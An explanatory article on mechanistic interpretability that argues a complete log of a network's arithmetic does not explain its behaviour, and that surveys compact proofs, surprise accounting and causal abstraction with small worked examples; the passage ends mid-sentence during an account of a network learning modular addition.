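# Why a complete log of a neural network's arithmetic does not explain it, and how far interpretability methods scale with model size

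## What a complete log of a neural network contains

Interpretability is the effort to understand what a neural network has learned and why it behaves as it does, rather than only observing its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the part of that effort that relates the network's behaviour to its internal computations, meaning its parameters and the values they produce during a run. Both definitions follow the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

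A neural network is a program that runs on ordinary computer chips, so anyone who has a copy can record every multiplication and addition it performs between receiving a question and producing an answer. The complete log is the record of every arithmetic operation in a run, together with its result. In one sense, then, researchers already know everything about the networks they study. Understanding what the log contains requires knowing how a network computes, and the computation is much simpler than the behaviour of a modern chatbot would suggest.

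### Units, layers and parameters

A neural network is built from units. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) describes a unit as multiplying each of its inputs by a weight, adding up the products and one more number (the bias), and passing the total through a fixed function. In its worked example, the inputs are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and the bias is 0.5, so the total is 0.87. The simplest fixed function, and perhaps the most common, is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It leaves a positive total alone and turns a negative one into zero, so here it would return 0.87. This treatment of negative totals matters because layers of weighted sums with no such function between them would only compute another weighted sum.

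The units are arranged in layers, and each unit takes the outputs of the layer before it. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. In this field, a neuron is one hidden unit, and its activation is the number it produces. The network's parameters are its weights and biases. A forward pass is one run from input to output.

Nobody sets the parameters of a sizeable network by hand. Training starts with arbitrary values and uses gradient descent to adjust them in small steps that reduce the network's error on a large set of examples. A language model's basic task is to predict the next piece of text. As Barez and colleagues put it, the designers therefore specify how the model learns but not what it learns. After training, the parameters stay fixed, so every forward pass uses the same ones.

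### A log short enough to read

A network with two hidden neurons, here called network A, is small enough to log in full:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
y = h1 − 2 × h2

The network has six weights (1 and 1 into h1, 1 and 1 into h2, then 1 and −2 into y) and three biases (0, −1 and 0). Jurafsky and Martin print nearly the same network, taken from an earlier textbook. Their version also applies a ReLU to the output, which makes no difference when the inputs are 0 or 1. For the input (1, 1), the complete log has fourteen lines.

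| Step | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | weight 1 × x1 | 1 |
| 2 | weight 1 × x2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 + 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 + bias 0 | 2 |
| 5 | ReLU(2), the activation h1 | 2 |
| 6 | weight 1 × x1 | 1 |
| 7 | weight 1 × x2 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 + 1 | 2 |
| 9 | 2 + bias −1 | 1 |
| 10 | ReLU(1), the activation h2 | 1 |
| 11 | weight 1 × h1 | 2 |
| 12 | weight −2 × h2 | −2 |
| 13 | 2 + (−2) | 0 |
| 14 | 0 + bias 0, the output y | 0 |

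Nothing is missing from this table. A reader who wanted to check the answer could do so with a pencil.

The other three inputs give equally short logs. For (0, 0), both hidden neurons and the output are 0. For (0, 1) and (1, 0), h1 is 1, h2 is 0 and the output is 1. The four cases together support a one-line description of network A: it outputs 1 when exactly one input is on. This function is called exclusive or (XOR), and Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit cannot compute it. The hidden layer gives (0, 1) and (1, 0) the same pair of activations, so one weighted sum is then enough to separate the cases. The one-line description covers only inputs of 0 or 1. It does not predict, for example, that network A outputs 0 for (2, 0).

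### The parts of a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. Their arithmetic is still mostly multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the results. The transformer adds a way of arranging that arithmetic to handle text of any length.

The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a list of numbers for each. That list is the starting value of the residual stream, the running list of numbers that the model keeps at every text position. Each layer takes the residual stream as its input and adds its own output back in. A standard layer does this twice, first with an attention module and then with a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network of the kind described above. If h is the residual stream on entering the layer, the two steps are:

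h′ = h + Attention(h)
h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The next layer starts from h″. Since every step is an addition, the residual stream at any depth equals the starting list plus everything the attention modules and MLPs have added so far. Barez and colleagues point to this additive structure as one reason transformers are amenable to study, because an analyst can split the total into the contributions of separate components. Their equations omit layer normalisation, a rescaling step that a complete log would have to include.

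Attention moves information between positions. An attention module consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head multiplies the residual stream at every position by three weight matrices to get three shorter lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update a position, the head multiplies that position's query, entry by entry, with the key at each position it can draw on, and sums the products to get one score per key. In a model that generates text, it can draw on the current position and those before it. The head divides the scores by the square root of the number of entries in the query, then applies a function called softmax, which turns them into positive fractions that add up to 1. It multiplies each position's value by that position's fraction and adds up the results. A fourth matrix converts this sum to the width of the residual stream, and the head adds it to the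 stream at the position being updated.

The MLP works on one position at a time. In the original design it computes W2 × ReLU(W1 × h + b1) + b2, where W1 and W2 are matrices of weights and b1 and b2 are lists of biases. The first matrix typically expands the residual stream into a much longer list, and each entry of that list, after the ReLU, is the activation of one neuron. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The second matrix brings the list back to the width of the residual stream.

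After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program usually draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. An exact log therefore also has to record the random draws. In *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, Gyges writes that each word of a machine-written poem depends on the user's message, the words already written, the parameters and a small random factor.

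### Models that use only some of their parameters

The design so far is dense, meaning that practically every parameter helps process every token. Many of the largest models are instead mixtures of experts. In these models, a layer has many smaller MLPs, called experts, in place of one big one, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Training determines which tokens go to which experts, and nobody assigns the experts subjects, despite their name.

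Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is an extreme case. According to the *Kimi K3* model card, it has 2.8 trillion parameters in 93 layers, and about 104 billion of them are active for any given token. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper on running the model efficiently, describes how an expert layer works. The router multiplies the token's list of 7,168 numbers by a matrix to get 896 scores, one per expert. It then adds an expert-specific correction to each score and selects the 16 experts with the highest results. These experts process a version of the token compressed to 3,584 numbers, and the layer combines their outputs in proportion to their uncorrected scores. Two more experts run on every token.

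Nearly all of K3's parameters are in its experts. Each expert has three matrices of 3,584 by 3,072, or about 33 million weights in total. With 896 experts in each of 92 layers, that comes to roughly 2.7 trillion weights, more than 98% of which are unused for any one token. A log of K3 would therefore list different weights for different tokens, and it would include the router's choices. K3's attention is also nonstandard, because 69 of the 93 layers carry forward a summary of fixed size instead of comparing each token with all the earlier ones.

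K3 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), which examined the released configuration, called it the largest open-weight release up to that point. Kimi conceded in the launch post that K3's overall performance trailed that of two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders mostly don't know how big the leading closed models are, because the companies that make them seldom disclose their size.

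### The length of the log

Network A already shows how to estimate the length of a log. Its table has six multiplications and six additions, for six weights. The same holds in general: each weight multiplies one number, and the product goes into one sum, so a dense model performs about two operations per parameter per token. (Biases need only an addition, but in a large model they are a tiny fraction of the parameters.)

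A dense model with 32 billion parameters, a moderate size by current standards, performs about 64 billion operations per token, or about 3.2 × 10^13 for an answer of 500 tokens, perhaps a page of text. Reading the log at one operation per second, without stopping, would take about a million years. At two bytes per result, the log would fill 64 terabytes. These figures are undercounts because they leave out the processing of the question and the attention scores, which the model computes by multiplying activations by one another, without using weights. For an answer of the same length, Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, performs about 10^14 operations, which would take a little over three million years to read.

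In practice, nobody needs to store the complete log. The parameters, the input and the random draws determine it, so a researcher can regenerate any part when needed. An exact replay must also keep the same order of operations, because computers round their results and the order in which a chip adds up a long sum can change the last digits.

### What full access allows

The first benefit is exact reproduction. The essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) contrasts this with the study of brains, where researchers can record only a limited number of neurons, for a limited time and with noise, and lose access to them when the probe comes out or the animal dies. In an artificial network, researchers can record every neuron on millions of inputs, and if they recorded the wrong thing, they can go back and record the same unchanged neurons again. Other laboratories can study the same neurons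 and build on one another's findings. For example, people who work on the image classifier InceptionV1 all know that neuron 447 in layer 4c detects cars.

An artificial network's connections are as accessible as its activations. Mapping which neurons connect to which in a brain is a major undertaking, and the finished map would still not give the strength of each connection. In an artificial network, those strengths are the weights, which are stored in a file. According to the essay, with enough patience one can sometimes read an algorithm directly from them. Its example is again an image model, whose early stages repeat the same weights across the picture and so contain only about 1,000 distinct neurons, few enough to study one by one. Language models don't repeat weights in a way that reduces the number of neurons like this, and the layers of a large one contain far too many to study by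 hand.

A researcher with this access can also stop a forward pass at any point, overwrite an activation and let the computation continue. In network A, with the input (1, 1), forcing h2 to 0 changes the output from 0 to 2, which confirms that h2 was lowering the output. The same operation works in networks of practical size. The essay describes how researchers removed trees and windows from an image generator's pictures by switching off certain neurons, and how they blinded a game-playing agent to one particular enemy while its other skills survived. Researchers can also edit the weights or replace part of a network with a handwritten version, as one group did with a large piece of an image model.

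Recording a complete log requires access to the model's parameters. Anyone with enough hardware can record one for an open-weight model, but for a closed model only the company and the people it gives access can do so. Outsiders who send questions to a closed model over the internet see the text of its answers and very little of the log.

Anyone who has a network's parameters has nothing further to measure in it. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) accept that the weights and elementary operations amount to "a complete description of the network and its computations", but add that neither they nor anyone they know feels able to say from this description how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

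## Why the log is not an explanation

Lillicrap and Kording still lack an explanation of the network. Philosophers have long argued about what makes a good explanation, but a few requirements are fairly uncontroversial, and a record of arithmetic meets none of them.

### What an explanation adds

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses the example of a pendulum. An observer could fill a notebook with the pendulum's position at every moment, or could write down one equation and the starting conditions, from which anyone could calculate everything in the notebook.

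The equation is short enough to remember. It applies to moments when nobody took a measurement and to changes nobody has made. For example, it shows that making the string four times as long doubles the time each small swing takes, which a notebook about one pendulum won't show. Its symbols also stand for physical quantities such as length, angle and the strength of gravity, whereas the notebook holds only columns of figures.

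An explanation of a neural network should likewise be short enough for a person to grasp, hold for inputs that nobody has run, predict what would happen if somebody altered the input or the network, and identify what the internal numbers stand for. Describing network A as computing exclusive or partly meets these requirements, but the complete log meets none of them. Someone with the log can run a new input, or overwrite an activation and watch the output, but each experiment only produces another log. An explanation would let them predict the result without running the network.

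An explanation has to be understandable as well as short. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is shorter than the document it encodes but no easier to understand. They want compressions that help a person understand, and which ones help depends on the concepts that person already has and what they intend to do. Someone who wants to nudge a model in a rough direction can use a less detailed explanation than someone who has to guarantee its behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want the explanation to follow the steps the network actually takes, rather than another route to the same outputs, and only experiments on the network can settle whether it does.

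### Three levels of description

The usual vocabulary for this gap comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, whose 1982 book *Vision* distinguishes three levels for describing a system that processes information. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why that is the right problem. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that lead from one to the other. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

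Suppose a small network has learned to output the largest of four numbers. At the computational level, it finds the maximum. At the algorithmic level, it might give most of its attention to the larger numbers and copy whatever it attends to. The implementation level consists of the weights, the matrix multiplications and the chips that perform them. A complete log describes only the implementation level, where, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi put it, researchers already know essentially all there is to know. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) also places weights and units at the implementation level.

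*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) introduces Marr's levels of analysis with his own example, bird flight. Nobody will find out how birds fly by studying feathers alone, because the shape of the feathers only starts to make sense once one knows some aerodynamics.

Two very different logs can also have the same explanation. Researchers often study small networks that learn modular addition, which is addition that wraps around, as on a clock. They had disagreed about whether separately trained networks solve it in the same way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes the disagreement partly to comparing networks at different levels. According to the paper, the circuits differ from one network to the next, but a single, more abstract solution covers them all. Comparing the networks' logs line by line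 would have shown only the differences.

For language models, explanations at the upper two of Marr's levels are still mostly missing. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), which sorts mechanistic work by these levels, describes the existing explanations as partial and limited to processes simpler than the high-level abilities that make these models interesting.

### Whether a short account exists

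Lillicrap and Kording doubt that anyone will be able to fill in those levels for a network that does something complicated. They start by contrasting a network with the program that trains it. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students learn to understand such code. After training, whatever the network has learned about cats and dogs is in its millions of weights.

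Lillicrap and Kording think that people have so far felt they understood something only when they had a compact description of it. Some tasks allow one. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows just three rules never loses. But when Lillicrap and Kording were writing, in 2019, nobody knew a compact way to judge a Go position, although people had long tried to distil the game into instruction books. They suspect that good play takes a vast number of rules, and that whichever few one picks, the rest still matter a good deal. The size of the game makes this plausible. Counting only reasonably likely games, at 800 moves with 100 options each, there are 10^1600 of them, and a rule that excluded half would leave 5 × 10^1599.

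A network that recognises objects also has to learn facts that can't be derived from general rules. Lillicrap and Kording give the example of balloons, which are made of rubber or foil, are often held by children or clowns, and are red in a famous song. People know similar things about thousands of other objects. Engineers have tried to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but could not readily get below about 100,000 parameters, and the smaller networks were no more readable than the originals.

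Researchers would need what Lillicrap and Kording call an intermediate language between the weights and the behaviour. Their test for such a language is whether a programmer could use it to write a good image classifier or Go player without training one. Lillicrap and Kording think gases are a misleading comparison for the brain. Some neuroscientists expect such a language to exist for the brain because physicists can describe a gas of countless atoms by its temperature and pressure. But the atoms of a gas are identical and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life.

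They conclude that researchers understand the training recipe (the architecture, the learning rule and the measure of error) far better than the trained network it produces, and that neuroscientists would do well to study how brains learn. They add that the recipe is more useful, since people can alter it to build something else. They leave open whether trained networks can be understood, writing that someone may yet understand an image classifier or prove that it cannot be done.

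Ierusalem and Senin (2019) replied within months in *What does it mean to understand?*, a list of numbered propositions in the manner of Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*. The first is that understanding the code does not amount to understanding the network, just as describing the brain in terms of physics would not amount to understanding the brain. The second is that compactness isn't what makes code understandable. Even if a network had 1,000 weights and its program ran to 10,000 lines, people would understand the program better, because they know it at every level of abstraction and can trace how a mistake at one level shows up at another. By contrast, when someone chooses a poor network architecture, often nobody can say why it was poor, and practitioners try things until something works.

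Ierusalem and Senin's own standard for understanding requires a description to cover the system at every level, leave nothing at the higher levels surprising given the lower ones, and survive new facts. Between two descriptions that do equally well, they prefer the more compact. Little in science would meet this standard, and they assert it more than they argue for it. But their first objection seems right, and it limits Lillicrap and Kording's conclusion. The recipe explains how the network came about, but not why it called this particular picture a cat.

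AlphaZero is another example of a system that can be completely specified without being explained. This Google DeepMind program learned Go, chess and shogi solely by playing against itself. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the mathematics of AI safety, observes that a random seed and a short program containing the rules of the games and the learning algorithm are in principle enough to specify everything about AlphaZero. Strictly speaking, then, its skill at Go is highly compressible. But the short program doesn't help explain why AlphaZero chose a move, because getting from the program to the weights means repeating the whole of training. A useful explanation has to be quick to apply as well as short. The ARC researcher tentatively suggests that the right description might be a series of programs,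 each longer than the last and faster to run.

Go is hard to compress because its simple rules have enormously complicated consequences. Facts about balloons are hard to compress because they are numerous and arbitrary, but this need not prevent a compact account of how a network uses them. No one can compress a telephone directory into a principle, but the method for finding a number in it takes one sentence to describe. Lillicrap and Kording come close to this view when they divide a theory of the brain into compact principles and incompressible data, and hope that the way the brain turns the data into computation may be understandable. They apply the division to learning, but it could apply equally to a trained network if the network stores its facts in one form and looks them up by a common procedure.

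Whether real networks do so is an empirical question, since a list of weights does not show which ones encode facts and which encode procedure. For a skill like judging a Go position, the complexity may well be in the procedure. The argument from compressibility is therefore a good reason not to expect a short and complete account of everything a large network has learned, but a much weaker reason to give up on short accounts of particular things the network does.

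### A chip with nothing hidden

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard methods of analysis to a system whose design was already known, to check whether the methods would recover it. The system was the MOS 6502, a chip that powered the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari video game console.

Brown (2014) had already asked the question as a thought experiment. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that all those with no picture have a damaged video card. She correctly concludes that the video card is necessary for a working display, but she learns almost nothing about how a computer works.

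Jonas and Kording could actually run such experiments on the 6502. Hobbyists had photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how all its 3,510 main transistors connect, and written a simulator accurate enough to run the original games. The simulator produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, recording the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the chip's behaviours, simulated ten seconds of each, and analysed the recordings as neuroscientists analyse recordings of brains.

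Jonas and Kording disabled transistors in a simulated microprocessor one at a time, forcing each permanently on, and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 each stopped two games, 186 stopped exactly one, and about 1,565 made no difference. The 186 perform simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that one game happens to need in its first moments and the others don't. A neuroscientist who got this result from a brain might wrongly conclude that some of them were specialized for Donkey Kong.

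The other methods also failed, but many of them produced results that looked like discoveries. The switching rates of some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel, although the five that Jonas and Kording singled out have no direct role in setting it. Activity averaged over regions of the chip showed rhythms much like a brain's, but the chip's rhythms are by-products of the computation and have no function. A statistical test of which regions influence which found some real connections, such as the one from the registers (small stores for the numbers in use) to the accumulator, which holds running results, but for Pitfall it missed the connection in the opposite direction. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals, some matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These matches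 are real, but someone who knew only about them would not know what the chip does.

Engineering students learn a description that does convey this. The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and changes its registers or memory accordingly. The part that does arithmetic contains adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. None of the analyses led to this hierarchy, and more data would not have helped, since the data were already complete.

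Jonas and Kording blame the methods and the experiments. Booting a game exercises many functions at once, so disabling one part of the chip cannot isolate any of them. Disabling transistors while the chip repeated a single operation would have been far more informative. Better theory would also have helped, because someone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one.

The lesson applies only partly to neural networks. Interpretability researchers can choose their inputs freely and make much finer interventions than disabling a transistor, so they can run the experiments that Jonas and Kording wished for. But engineers designed the 6502 in tidy modules, and the results could be checked against a textbook description. Nobody designed the inner workings of a trained network, and it comes with no such description. The study does show that researchers can record everything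 a system does and still fail to understand it, and that a striking correlation between a part and a behaviour can mean very little.

### Proof length as a measure of understanding

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to evaluate an explanation of a network numerically, by using it to prove that the network performs well and then measuring how long the proof is and how much performance it guarantees.

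Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had a single layer with one attention head, no MLP, and about 8,300 parameters. On average, the models gave the right answer for 99.92% of the possible inputs. The researchers worked out how one model found the largest number, then checked that the others worked the same way. The attention head scores each number by its size, giving it about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and then copies what it attends to. The order of the four numbers hardly matters.

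A proof in this setting has two parts. One is a calculation that takes a model's weights and returns a figure. The other is a general argument that the figure can never be higher than the model's true accuracy. The argument is short, so the length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. Gross and colleagues devised 102 strategies, which fall into three groups. These are typical results, averaged over the 151 models:

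| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2^47 (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 (about 34 million) | 95.31% | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 (about 2 million) | 70.2% | 2^13 |

The first proof runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs, which amounts to making a complete log of every possible run. It gives a perfect guarantee but no insight. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), a later paper in the same line of work, calls this the null interpretation. The last column of the table counts the numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the model's behaviour if the proof's assumptions were right. For the first proof, that is about a billion, one for each of the 64 scores the model computes on each input.

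The cubic proof uses some knowledge of the architecture. The model is simple enough that Gross and colleagues could show that if it gets certain simpler inputs right, it must also get the more varied ones right. The simpler inputs contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last in the sequence and one other. The work then grows with the third power of the vocabulary size instead of the fifth, and the proof is about four million times shorter.

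The sub-cubic proofs use the full explanation. Since attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, a proof can group all the numbers well below the maximum and assume that the model faces the worst of them. Such worst-case assumptions weaken the guarantee, but a proof can limit the loss by splitting a quantity into its average and a small remainder and assuming the worst only about the remainder. Without this trick, a sub-cubic proof of about the same length guarantees only 34.9% accuracy.

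Shorter proofs therefore tend to give weaker guarantees, but how much weaker depends on the quality of the explanation. Several of the short proofs treat the attention scores as if they depended only on size. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be stronger for models in which this was closer to the truth. Gross and colleagues could not find a way to bound the copying step with little computation, apparently because they did not understand how the weights carry it out. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using compact proofs to grade explanations found by other means, since both accuracy and simplicity improve the proof.

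This grading scheme is attractive because nobody can fake a proof with a plausible story. But the test case is tiny, and Gross and colleagues admit that their proofs taught them nothing really new about it. They also ran into a problem that seems likely to get worse as models grow. When they replaced each of the matrices behind the attention scores with a simplified version, the errors were small in practice. But a proof has to allow for the errors all adding up in the most damaging way, and on that assumption the total error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel.

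### Surprise accounting

ARC, which helped fund the work, argues in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) that guarantees of this kind are unworkable for large networks, though it is optimistic about explanation. A proof must account for every way the parts of a network could interact, including ways unrelated to the behaviour in question. Most of these interactions are probably just noise, but proving that something has no structure is notoriously hard. For instance, mathematicians believe that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, but in 2024 a proof was considered out of reach.

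But there is a good informal argument about π. Nobody has found any pattern in its digits, so the best guess is that each digit appears a tenth of the time. ARC wants to reason about neural networks in the same way. Its "heuristic explanation" assumes that the parts of a network are unrelated except where someone has pointed out a relation, and makes a best estimate on that basis. For the models that pick the largest number, ARC's heuristic explanation roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the errors instead of assuming the worst about them. Its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees did.

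A heuristic explanation can be wrong if there is structure that nobody has noticed, so we need a way to tell good explanations from poor ones. ARC proposes surprise accounting for this purpose. The total surprise is the surprise in the explanation itself (how many things had to turn out a particular way) plus the surprise that remains once we have the explanation. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a fair coin toss.

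ARC's worked example is a circuit of logic gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coin tosses all coming up heads, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

A first attempt at an explanation is that the last gate is an OR gate, which outputs TRUE three times out of four on random inputs. Specifying that it is an OR rather than an AND takes 1 bit. The remaining surprise is 256 × log2(1/0.75), or about 106.25 bits, for a total of about 107.25 bits.

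The circuit has two halves of the same shape. In the first layer, wherever one half has a NOT gate, the other lacks one, and in later layers the NOT gates match. Describing this pattern takes another 15 bits, one for each pair of positions. The pattern implies that the two halves tend to disagree slightly, which raises the estimated chance of TRUE from 75% to about 78%. The total barely changes, to 107.17 bits, so the observation is of little benefit by this measure.

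This pattern becomes useful when combined with another. Wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. There are seven such pairs, so describing them takes 7 bits and brings the explanation to 23 bits. Together, the patterns imply that one half always computes the opposite of the other. One half is therefore always TRUE, so the final OR gate must output TRUE and no surprise is left. The total has dropped from 256 bits to 23. There is no need to look further, because ARC built the circuit by choosing one half at random and making the other its negation, and put in no other pattern.

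Surprise accounting deals sensibly with facts like those about balloons. If a network has memorised arbitrary facts, ARC counts a plain lookup table as an explanation of its answers, provided that no other explanation has a lower total surprise. If the network is in fact using some regularity, an explanation that includes the regularity will have a lower total than the table.

### Explanations for algorithms to read

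ARC has since moved away from the idea that a person should be able to understand the explanation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) envisages explanations in a formal language that may be as long and unreadable as the network. An algorithm would use such an explanation to estimate how the network behaves on average over a range of inputs. The benchmark is to run the network on random inputs and average the results.

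The appeal of this kind of explanation is clearest for rare events. Suppose a disaster happens only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a chance of one in a million. The chance of disaster is 10^-18, so measuring it would take about 10^18 random runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each one separately, with about three million runs in all, and multiply the results. Such an explanation need not be short enough for a person to read, but it must still cover inputs that nobody has run. Whether to call it an explanation is partly a matter of taste, but it would certainly be useful.

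The method works for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of MLPs with random weights without running any inputs through them. Their algorithm starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the averages of the activations, how they vary together and some finer statistics. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it beat random sampling across a very wide range of amounts of compute, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. But random weights are the ideal case for assuming that there is no structure. Training adds structure, and the ARC researcher who wrote about AlphaZero concedes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem about finding it. ARC plans to watch training and record each piece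 of structure as it forms, which gives a new use to Lillicrap and Kording's preference for the recipe.

Researchers still completely understand only very small trained networks. In January 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a set of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks, as a challenge to anyone trying to understand networks completely. The largest that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

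## How a higher-level description is tested

Someone who can't explain a whole network can still propose a simple algorithm for one thing it does and test whether the network follows the same steps. The main theory of such tests is causal abstraction. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) offer this theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, hoping to rule out "just-so" stories unrelated to how a network works.

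### Two networks with the same answers

Network A, the two-neuron network logged earlier, computes exclusive or when its inputs are 0 or 1. So does network B:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
y = h1 + h2

| Input | Network A: h1, h2 | Network A: y | Network B: h1, h2 | Network B: y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
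| (1, 1) | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 2, 1 | 0 | 2, 0 | 2 |

The two networks give the same answers to the first four inputs. Their answers to (2, 0) differ, which shows that the networks are different but doesn't explain how either one works.

Suppose someone proposes that a network counts the inputs that are on and subtracts 2 if both are on, with h1 holding the count and h2 signaling whether both are on. To test the claim about h2, a researcher runs the network on (1, 1) and copies the value of h2 into a run on (1, 0). In the proposed algorithm, this changes "both on" to yes but leaves the count at 1, so the output should be 1 − 2 = −1.

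Network A does output −1. In network B, the copied value of h2 is 0, so the output stays at 1 and the claim is false. In network A, whenever h1 is 1, the inputs add up to 1 and h2 is 0, so only an intervention can show how h2 affects the output while h1 stays at 1.

With four inputs to run and four to copy from, there are 16 swaps. Network A behaves as the algorithm predicts in all of them. Network B does so in only six, and in four of those the input is paired with itself, so the swap changes nothing. A different algorithm correctly predicts network B's behavior in all 16 swaps. In that algorithm, h1 signals that only the first input is on, h2 signals that only the second is on, and the output is the sum of h1 and h2.

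### The formal condition

Let L be the network with all its activations, and H the algorithm with all its variables. In the definition that Geiger and colleagues use, an alignment gives each variable of H its own group of activations in L, together with a rule for translating the values of that group into values of the variable. Activations that no variable needs go into a leftover group. The rules make up a map, τ, from states of the network to states of the algorithm. They also fix a second map, ω, from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. H is a causal abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

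τ(state of L under i) = state of H under ω(i)

Altering the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the alteration and then running the algorithm with it. For network A, τ maps h1 to the count and h2 to "both on", and ω maps "set h2 to 1" to "set 'both on' to yes".

Copying h2 from one run into another is an interchange intervention, which sets chosen activations in a run on one input (the base) to the values they take on another (the source). Most values that a researcher could write into a network have no counterpart in the algorithm. Setting h2 to 0.37, for instance, corresponds neither to both inputs being on nor to at least one being off. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) therefore suggests that, for neural networks, it may be more natural to consider only interventions with values that actually arise in the model. Asiaee (2026), in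 *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes related work that also intervenes on activations, including a 2020 study tracing gender bias through the layers of a transformer.

The formal condition either holds or fails, but in practice researchers use a graded score called interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. For the counting algorithm, network A scores 100% and network B 37.5%. If the base and the source were always the same input, IIA would equal ordinary accuracy. A language model has too many pairs of inputs to test them all. *PLOT* (2026) cautions that a high IIA supports a proposed correspondence only on the pairs tested and does not by itself establish an exact abstraction.

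Geiger and colleagues show that every alignment abstracts away detail through some combination of ignoring variables, merging several into one, and treating different values as the same. The right amount of detail depends on the purpose. They borrow a philosopher's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecked because the target was crimson would be misleading, since it would have pecked at scarlet too.

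In network A, each variable has its own neuron. Larger networks often spread a variable over many neurons, and Geiger and colleagues describe a small model that illustrates how to test such variables. The model rotates its two inputs by 20 degrees, so that (1, 0) produces activations of about 0.94 and −0.34, and (0, 1) produces 0.34 and 0.94. Each activation depends on both inputs, so swapping one activation disturbs the information about both inputs. To change only one input's value, a researcher can use a distributed interchange intervention, which rotates the activations back by 20 degrees, swaps one of the resulting numbers, and rotates forward again. This is harder in a real network because nobody knows the right rotation in advance.

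### A network that adds on a circle

The weights of networks A and B are easy to read. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the algorithm of a network whose weights came from training. The network, a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, learned addition modulo 113 (so 100 + 50 = 37). They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised these but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to answer nearly all of the others correctly.

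The algorithm treats numbers as angles. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The lists of numbers that the network looks up for the inputs a and b contain cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). The attention heads and the MLP combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The output weights then give every candidate answer c a score:

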